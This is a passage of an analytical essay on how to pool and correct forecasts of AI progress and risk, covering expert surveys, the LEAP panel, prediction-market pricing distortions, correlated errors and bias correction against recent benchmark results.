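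Ranges and scenarios raise a similar problem. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, while LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%. A range that includes both is usually too wide to guide a decision, and dropping either estimate gives that forecaster zero weight. Likewise, leaving out a scenario treats it as too unlikely to affect the plan.

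A decision implies a probability even if the decision-maker refuses to state one. In the original example, choosing to wait means treating early arrival as less than 10% likely. Ezra Karger, who worked on the 2022 tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts and that he wanted to make them explicit.

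In the 2025 essay, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models, while accepting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That makes sense only if they think such an AI is unlikely enough, or far enough away, for the benefits to outweigh the danger. But a choice like this implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, so a planner can often make it without a precise forecast.

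### When the range settles the choice

If every forecast lies on the same side of the threshold, the planner doesn't need a pool. The linear and log-odds pools always fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, so either would lead to the same decision. Extremizing is an exception because it can push the result outside that range.

Suppose "early" in the example means by 2039. The LEAP experts' median answers imply a chance of roughly 20%, and Kokotajlo, whose reported median for a comparable system is 2028, must put it above 50%. Both forecasts favor preparing, although their medians are decades apart. Some individual LEAP experts may be below 10%, so this conclusion holds only for someone willing to rely on the group's medians.

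The range of risk estimates in the 2024 project settles fewer decisions. Whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%, a safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than 0.12% of the loss it would avert, and not worth buying if it costs more than 20% of that loss. If the cost falls in between, the planner has to decide how much weight each group deserves.

Growiec and Prettner argue that spending on AI safety is worthwhile even if the probability of extinction is low. In their economic model, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce that probability under a wide variety of assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such reasoning can become a Pascal's wager, because if extinction counts as an unlimited loss, any probability above zero justifies any expense. The objection is weaker when the loss is finite, since the probability needed to justify spending can then be below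 every forecast but still above zero.

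## Whether surveys, panels and market prices can be pooled together

A planner whose threshold for acting lies between the forecasts needs to pool them. The usual inputs are surveys of AI researchers, expert panels such as LEAP, and prediction markets. Every pooling rule requires forecasts of the same event. If one source forecasts when machines will first be able to do every job, and another forecasts when a panel will agree that AGI exists, their average doesn't forecast either event.

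### From three answers to a curve

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 AI researchers answered questions about dozens of milestones. Half of them gave the number of years until the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats produce three points on a curve of cumulative probability. The survey's authors turned these into a forecast in two steps:

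1. For each respondent, they chose the gamma distribution (one of a family of lopsided curves that start at zero) that came closest to the three points, judged by the squared gaps in probability.
2. For each year, they averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves, which is a linear pool.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much each choice matters. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, the pooled forecast barely changed.

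The pooling rule mattered more. Taking the median probability for each year, instead of the mean, gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. Pooling log-odds or averaging years was worse, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which have infinite log-odds, and a few named dates so distant that they swamped the average. For a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

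The largest difference came from the choice of question. Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the years in which the pooled probability reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

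| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A planner with a cost ratio of 4, who needs the 20th percentile, could therefore get 2031, 2048 or 2051 from the same survey.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The published medians, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, were 69 years apart. The wording and order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the occupations question came after several about particular jobs, which may have made people think harder about obstacles. Adoption shouldn't explain any of the gap, because both definitions were about feasibility alone. But Sarma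 and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment too, which makes the gap look more reasonable than it is.

Adamczewski combined the questions because readers otherwise pick the one they prefer. Among 20 papers citing the survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones, and six of those gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks. That is a good reason to publish a combined headline figure, but someone pooling the survey with other forecasts should use the question that best matches theirs and report how much the other answer differed.

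### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two answer formats also disagree, even when the definition is the same. These are the median answers for high-level machine intelligence:

| Years ahead | Chance, when the survey fixed the years | Chance, when the survey fixed the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | not asked | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | not asked |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | not asked |
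| 50 | not asked | 90% |

Respondents asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 40 years away. For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer among those asked for probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of those asked for a year put the 50% point earlier than that. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing usually shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

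Neither format has been shown to be closer to what people believe. Adamczewski pools both, while noting that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of saying that experts disagree. The difference in format also distorts comparisons between sources. Traders in a market contract with a deadline estimate a probability by a fixed year, the format that produced later dates in the survey, while LEAP's published dates for AGI are years matched to fixed probabilities. Traders could look more skeptical than LEAP's experts for this reason alone.

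Estimates of catastrophe can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as extinction got similar answers in its own survey, with medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. But those versions varied the description of the event, so they don't rule out a large effect from the answer scale.

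The date of a survey matters too. AI Impacts surveyed another group in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". These forecasts leave out almost two years of developments in AI, which can change forecasts a lot. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at the end of 2024, already above the median earlier forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after that result gave much higher forecasts. A pool of both groups would have depended mostly on how many people answered before it.

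### Predicting what a panel will say

LEAP's AGI question depends on whether a majority of panelists agree that AGI exists. This gives a vague milestone a clear test, but forecasters have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 90% chance that a system meeting the definition will exist before the 2100 deadline, and a 90% chance that a majority would then recognize it. The panelist's answer to the question should be 81%.

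The panel could easily recognize the technology years after it arrives. To apply the definition strictly, panelists would have to compare AI with strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. They may disagree even about current AI. After the first LEAP report, one of its authors said that some people thought its "slow progress" scenario for 2030 had already happened, while a critic thought the same scenario described something close to AGI. The panel is also due to run only through 2028, so it may not exist in 2050 to give the opinion being forecast.

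The Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone in two ways in the same summary. The full definition compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile, but a footnote refers to AI that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who uses the footnote to match the forecast to another source will match the wrong event.

The institute made a more serious mistake with an earlier question. It asked experts what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

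In November 2025 critics pointed out that a share of votes is different from a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The expected share of panelists choosing a scenario equals its probability only if every panelist would recognize the right scenario. If 60% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a world that matched it, and 10% would do so in any other world, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of 26%, because 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%. If those two shares were 40% and 20%, the same expected share would imply a probability of 15%.

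The author who replied to the critics defended the method as a way to reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer. By early December the institute had changed the wording in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which now describes the figure as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Because the figure is an expected share, it shouldn't be pooled with probabilities. The newer AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks directly for the probability of a majority.

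### Why a price can differ from a probability

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events for real money. Manifold is similar but uses play money. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them, so its published number is already a pool.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI exists ten years from now and nothing otherwise. In the simplest case, a trader who believes the chance is 40% will buy at any price below 40 cents and sell above it. If everyone held that belief, the price would settle at 40 cents. Several things can move the price away from 40 cents.

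Market prices for distant events can be distorted because traders' money is tied up until the contract resolves. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere and nothing on the exchange, a dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today. Someone certain that AGI won't arrive in that time would therefore pay at most 61 cents for the "no" side. Since "yes" and "no" together cost $1, this trader has no reason to bet against "yes" until its price rises above 39 cents. A "yes" contract that everyone considers worthless could stay at 20 cents for years. Two traders who both plan to hold to the end will trade with each other only if their probabilities are at least 63 percentage points apart. Traders who expect to sell early are less constrained, and an exchange can remove most of the problem by paying interest on stakes.

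Market prices are informative when many people are ready to correct them. In a simple model where traders bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If someone with $900 puts the probability at 10% and someone with $100 puts it at 60%, a contract that pays $1 trades at 15 cents. The price in a small market may therefore mostly reflect the opinion of its richest trader. The Manifold market *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance* of full automation after 2080 stood at 69% with apparently only four traders. It is also a forecast of what a survey will report, so it does not belong in a pool of dates for the automation itself.

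Traders forecast whether a contract will pay out, which may differ from whether the event they care about happens. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving, and the exchange has an 80% chance of recognizing it if it arrives and a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it if it doesn't. The contract then pays with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. A dispute over one question can also affect another. A Metaculus question on superintelligence counts the time since an earlier milestone, "weak AGI", so a dispute over when that milestone was reached could leave the superintelligence question unsettled. In March 2026, the creator of a Manifold market on the median extinction risk in the next AI Impacts survey had to specify which survey counted.

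Nobody can collect on a contract that pays if humanity dies out, so "yes" is worth nothing to a buyer who holds it to the end, however likely extinction is. Contracts on the arrival of AGI have a milder version of this problem. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline, and in a quarter of those cases everyone is dead or money is useless before the payout, then "yes" pays in 30% of worlds and "no" in 60%. Traders who care only about money they can spend will therefore price "yes" at 30/90, or 33 cents. They would set the same price if they thought AGI had a 50% chance and half of the AGI worlds paid nothing. People who expect catastrophe sometimes avoid this problem by taking the money now and promising to repay more later if the world is still intact.

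These effects work in different directions, and an outsider can't tell how large each one is. Slow correction can hold up the price of an unlikely event, while doubts about survival lower the price of an AGI contract. A busy real-money contract that resolves within a few months is little affected by any of them, so its price can go into a pool like any other forecast. The price of a contract with a deadline decades away is better used as a rough check on the pool than as part of it.

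### Putting the forecasts on one scale

Before pooling, an analyst should choose one event and translate each forecast into a forecast of it, which can take a lot of work. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the AI Futures Project's latest milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of its forecasters now expect the milestone to arrive in 2027.

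| Source | What AI must be able to do | What else the forecast requires or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, tasks question | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption |
| LEAP | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The system is on sale, and most panelists agree that it qualifies |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research, without human researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

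The definitions sometimes imply which milestone should come first. The survey's milestone includes physical work and LEAP's does not, so LEAP's should come first or at about the same time. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later median, 2050 compared with 2047, even though they answered more than two years later and assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100. Commercial release and panel agreement could account for some delay, but the reversal suggests that the groups also have different beliefs about progress. Pooling their forecasts can still make sense, because pooling is meant to combine different beliefs about the same event.

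When one milestone leads to another, the forecaster can supply the time between them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2032. Whichever happens, the forecaster thinks AGI as LEAP defines it is equally likely to follow after 2, 6 or 15 years. Then:

- if the researcher arrives in 2027, AGI follows in 2029, 2033 or 2042, so the chance of AGI by 2035 is two-thirds
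- if it arrives in 2032, AGI follows in 2034, 2038 or 2047, so the chance is one-third

The overall chance of AGI by 2035 is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or 53%. Someone who put the original forecast into a pool of AGI dates without adjusting it would have entered 100%. The estimate of the gap between automated research and AGI should come from the same forecaster where possible, since people who expect automated research soon often expect later progress to be faster too.

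Forecasts that rest on different assumptions also need to be put on a common basis before they are pooled. If a forecaster gives 60% by 2030 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. If the forecaster hasn't given a probability for the slowdown case, the analyst has to supply one and should publish it as the analyst's own.

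### When the sources read one another

Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, so they treat the shift toward earlier dates in all three as a stronger signal. The methods differ, but the people using them see much of the same evidence. Survey respondents can look up a Metaculus forecast, traders read expert surveys, and model designers know what both groups think.

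In November 2026, many forecasters revised their forecasts because of one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had not expected this much acceleration so soon. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the group moved to 2027 because of the report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other revisions that followed, including those of the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who also interviewed Christiano about the subject. It is reasonable to change a forecast after important news, but if METR's estimate is too high, all these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason,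 and an analyst who counts them as separate confirmations will be too confident.

Double counting can also shift the pooled date. Suppose a market's central date is 2035, while an expert's own evidence points to 2055. The expert averages the two dates and publishes 2045. An analyst who then averages the market's date with the expert's published date gets 2040. This gives the market three-quarters of the weight, half directly and a quarter through the expert, although the analyst meant to count the two equally. Counting each body of evidence once gives 2045.

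In principle the analyst can undo this. If the expert gave the market a weight *v*, then:

expert's own date = (published date − *v* × market date) / (1 − *v*)

With *v* at one-half, this recovers 2055. But if the analyst wrongly believes *v* was one-quarter, the answer is 2048. Few experts could say exactly how much a market influenced them, so it is more reliable to ask for their forecasts *before* showing them anyone else's, and then ask again afterward. The first answers are better for pooling with the market, and the second answers show how far people move toward it. Asking twice doesn't remove the influence of news that everyone has already read, but the analyst can at least treat forecasters who relied on the same report or model as a group.

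### Asking everyone the same question

Asking each group the same questions would show how much of their disagreement comes from wording. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic the same questions. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs.

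People can interpret the same question differently. Sacher and colleagues report that most of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could take over at least 80% of their current job by 2030. A programmer and a nurse answering that question have different work in mind. Also, 39% of adults expect a Nobel-level discovery, but that share can't be pooled as a 39% chance of one.

Forecasts are easier to compare on short-term questions with published answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts of AI benchmark results at the end of 2025. The median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some forecasters seem to have expected AI companies to keep high hacking scores to themselves. A low forecast could therefore have meant that the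 forecaster expected weak hacking skills or expected companies not to publish high scores, and these should have been separate questions.

For long-range forecasts, it would be most useful to ask survey respondents, panelists and traders a common question in the same month, with the same definition, deadline and assumptions. A random half of the respondents and panelists would name years and the rest would give probabilities, so the analyst could measure the framing effect in each group. If the groups' dates then came much closer together, most of the original gap came from differences between the questions. If the dates stayed twenty years apart, the analyst could pool them as real disagreement, though it might take until the 2040s to learn which group was right.

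## Whether AI forecasters err in the same direction

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but keeps any error that everyone shares. People who forecast AI see much of the same evidence, so a large part of their error could be shared.

### How much error survives averaging

Suppose *m* forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, with error variance *s*², and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *m* variances of *s*² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *r* × *s*², divided by *m*². This simplifies to:

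variance of the average = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*)

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below *r* × *s*². If *r* is 0.6, the average of ten forecasts has 64% of the variance of a single forecast, and the average of a thousand has 60%. The table shows the typical error of the average, in years, when each forecaster's typical error is ten years.

| Correlation between errors | 1 forecaster | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
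|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

The error that the forecasts share doesn't show in their spread, because it moves them all together. With a correlation of 0.6, the ten dates have a standard deviation of only about 6.3 years. An analyst who assumed independent errors would divide 6.3 by the square root of ten and expect the average to be off by two years, when the real figure is eight.

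The shared error considered so far makes forecasts too late on some questions and too early on others. Forecasters may also share a *bias*, an error in the same direction across questions. The pool's average squared error is then its variance plus the square of the bias. If the ten forecasters in the last row are also six years too late on average, the average squared error is 64 + 36 = 100, and the pool is typically wrong by ten years.

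On a single question, nobody can tell whether forecasters share a bias or all had the same bad luck. Over many unrelated questions, the luck averages out and the bias remains, so an analyst can estimate the bias and subtract it.

### Where AI moved faster than the forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides one of the best-documented tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 of its 172 questions to resolve. The tournament had 169 participants, and they gave low probabilities to what AI went on to do:

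| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four. If the outcomes were as strongly correlated as the forecasts allowed, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The forecasts were poor in either case, but the failure is much less surprising if the outcomes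 were correlated.

The Olympiad result also involved some luck. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. A less favorable set of problems might have delayed the medal, though probably not for long. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

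Across the tournament's resolved questions, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so their errors were far from identical. But there was no sign that the median beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which made trend extension more accurate.

Newer panels have also forecast progress that was too slow. In the LEAP survey that closed on May 11, 2026, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of software task, in human expert time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A further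 gain of just over 24 minutes in the more than seven months left in the year would exceed the superforecasters' median, the highest of the three.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

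Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. The largest error was in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

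### Where forecasts were close or too fast

The 421 people in Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 did much better on benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
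| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench. They were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, whereas most LEAP panelists gave lower numbers, even though they were asked some months later about a date a year further off. Epoch AI's respondents came mainly through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which organized the survey, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. One crowd may therefore share a bias that another doesn't have. This is a practical reason to recruit a panel from several communities, because people who learned about AI from different sources are likely to have less correlated errors.

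Even this crowd underestimated revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a median forecast of $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the gap. But Epoch AI estimates that from the correct figure, growth at the top of the range many respondents had in mind would have produced only about $19 billion.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate, and some have been too high. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

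Company leaders have mostly predicted AI advances too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promise within six months takes six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and four had failed. The failures included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent public predictions, so its failure rate isn't a fair estimate for forecasters in general, but its results do show that the errors don't all go one way.

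The scenario *AI 2027* was moderately too fast in most respects. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. Eighteen months at that pace would leave the world roughly two to five months behind the scenario. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a story in August 2021 about the years to 2026. He reviewed its accuracy in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The story was right that AI would not drive GDP growth by 2026, but it underestimated how many people would use chatbots and overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories and how much AI propaganda there would be. So even an unusually good AI forecaster can err in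 different directions on different subjects.

The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in two other technologies, so their error on AI did not come from a general assumption that new technology disappoints. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less in 2024 than it did. The median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, while the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

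### Forecasts that are too late fail first

For forecasts with distant dates, early results are misleading. Suppose a panel forecasts that ten milestones will all arrive in 2035, and half will arrive before then and half after. In 2030, every milestone that has arrived will have come earlier than forecast. The panel will appear strongly biased toward late dates, even though its errors are balanced, because nobody can yet count the milestones that will arrive after 2035.

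This affects some of the best-known evidence. In 2016 and 2022, the researcher Katja Grace asked AI experts when AI would reach the same 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored both surveys in 2023. The 2016 panel's dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, while the 2022 panel's were too late for nine and too early for none. But the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so none of its dates could have been proved too early by 2023.

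The 2022 forecasts were still bad. The experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If their forecasts were well calibrated, one would expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. At least three of the nine had happened before the survey began, including a poker milestone reached in 2019 that the experts predicted for 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, and the experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

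Alexander suggests that experts partly choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. The median change between the surveys was three years, when it would have been zero if experts had kept their 2016 dates and six if they had kept each milestone the same number of years away. This habit does little harm while a milestone is far off, but it makes forecasts too late once the milestone is close.

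Todd's scoring has a milder version of the timing problem. In October 2026, a forecast of the highest benchmark score by December could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. The 2022 tournament's benchmark questions and Epoch AI's survey are better evidence of bias because the dates they covered have passed. Forecasts in the tournament clearly tended to underestimate progress, while the results for 2025 are mixed.

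### Adding a constant to the pool

The simplest *bias correction* takes the pool's average error on past questions and adds it to the next forecast with the sign reversed:

corrected date = pooled date + average of (actual date − forecast date)

Suppose a panel forecast the dates of five milestones, and its forecasts were too late by seven, five, four and one years for four of them and too early by two years for the fifth. The average of actual minus forecast is −3 years, so correcting for this error moves a pooled date of 2050 to 2047. Reweighting the panel toward its more accurate members can reduce a bias that only some of them have, but correcting a bias they all share requires adding a constant, such as the −3 years here, to the pooled date.

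The case for adjusting a panel's AI forecasts is that several kinds of forecaster have predicted progress too late, on several kinds of question, and that these errors have plausible causes. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he set his forecasts between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. At low scores, steady progress tends to double them, so going from 10% to 20% is about the same step as going from 2% to 4%. If most of a panel makes such mistakes, an analyst who doesn't adjust its forecast is publishing a number they have good reason to think is wrong.

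The correction doesn't always help, though. Let *β* be the true bias and *σ* the typical size of the pool's remaining error. Without a correction, the expected squared error is *σ*² + *β*². Subtracting a bias estimated from *n* independent questions removes *β*² but adds the noise in the estimate:

expected squared error after correction = *σ*² + *σ*²/*n*

So the correction is worthwhile only if the bias *β* is larger than *σ*/√*n*. With a typical remaining error of eight years and five independent questions, the bias has to exceed 3.6 years.

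Evidence from other forecasts suggests that correcting a shared bias improves accuracy only modestly, even with plenty of data. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied prediction markets on whether the market's creator would achieve a personal goal, and found that traders systematically overestimate the chance of success. It fitted a correction to 11,435 markets from before 2025 and tested it on later ones. The correction lowered the Brier score of the final prices by 1.5%. A correction to prices from one day after each market opened lowered their score by 2.5%. Most of the Brier score comes from events that nobody could have predicted confidently, and removing a bias doesn't change that part.

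### Whether there is enough evidence to correct AI forecasts

Large forecasting crowds show no general bias that an analyst could use to correct AI forecasts. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved forecasts and found that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. Its published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), adds that finer analysis found systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi and Polymarket, also warns that combining subjects can hide large differences between them. A correction for AI therefore has to come from forecasts about AI, which are much scarcer.

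Small samples easily suggest a bias that may not exist. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes 160 Polymarket contracts priced at 55 cents or less. The prices implied that 60 would pay out, and 50 did. If the contracts were independent, luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Metaculus similarly could neither establish nor rule out a bias in the community's forecasts on its first 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The community's Brier score was 0.207, clearly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

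Recent AI questions are also far from independent, so a bias is as hard to estimate as an individual forecaster's skill. The acceleration Todd describes would have made nearly every benchmark forecast too low at once. In the extreme case, many such misses provide no more evidence of bias than one.

A correction fitted mechanically to the tournament's four AI results would go badly wrong. Suppose an analyst adds a constant to the log-odds of each forecast, choosing the constant that best fits those results. All four events happened, so a higher constant always fits better, and the best one is infinite. It would raise every probability on new questions to 100%.

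The direction of the bias has changed before. A correction based on the 2016 expert survey would have been close to zero and would not have improved the 2022 panel's forecasts. In 2021, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* checked whether the site's forecasters had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, using forecasts made before the answers became obvious. Open Philanthropy (2023) summarizes the result, from 64 questions, as weak and inconclusive evidence that they expected faster progress than occurred. An analyst who corrected for this would have moved forecasts later just before a period in which AI progressed faster than forecast.

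Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected both of his by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward. Among the 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026, expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-point scale. If a panel's dates used to be six years too late and it has since moved them four years earlier, they are now two years too late. Subtracting the old six years would make them four years too early, a larger error than leaving them alone. The METR forecasts from spring 2026 suggest that this learning is incomplete, since actual progress nearly exceeded them before the survey closed.

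Benchmarks may be a poor guide to AGI, which would have to do well in jobs across the economy. Forecasters have not consistently underestimated how quickly AI would affect the economy. Epoch AI cites Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness.

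Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions in five areas in January 2026. In August its author judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but progress was uneven. Mathematics was well ahead of expectations and games somewhat ahead, while video and logistics were roughly on track. AI was still far from organizing a wedding. The author had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favor AI, and decided against mechanically raising the probabilities of more extreme milestones.

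The benchmark record provides even less basis for correcting forecasts of catastrophe. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Knowing that someone underestimated MMLU scores doesn't show whether their probability of extinction is too high or too low.

### How large a correction the evidence supports

These objections favor a small correction, though they don't show that the best one is zero. The formula for shrinking weights toward equality also applies here. If *p* is the probability that the bias on past questions carries over to AGI, and the bias is otherwise zero, the best share of the estimated bias to subtract is:

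share = *p* × *β*² / (*β*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose the bias on past questions was six years, the remaining error is eight years, the record is equivalent to five independent questions and *p* is 40%. The share is then 0.30, so the analyst should move the pooled date a little under two years earlier. LEAP's conditional median of 2050 would become 2048. These inputs are all guesses. With a past bias of six years, though, a shift of five years or more would require both a much longer record and much more confidence that the bias carries over.

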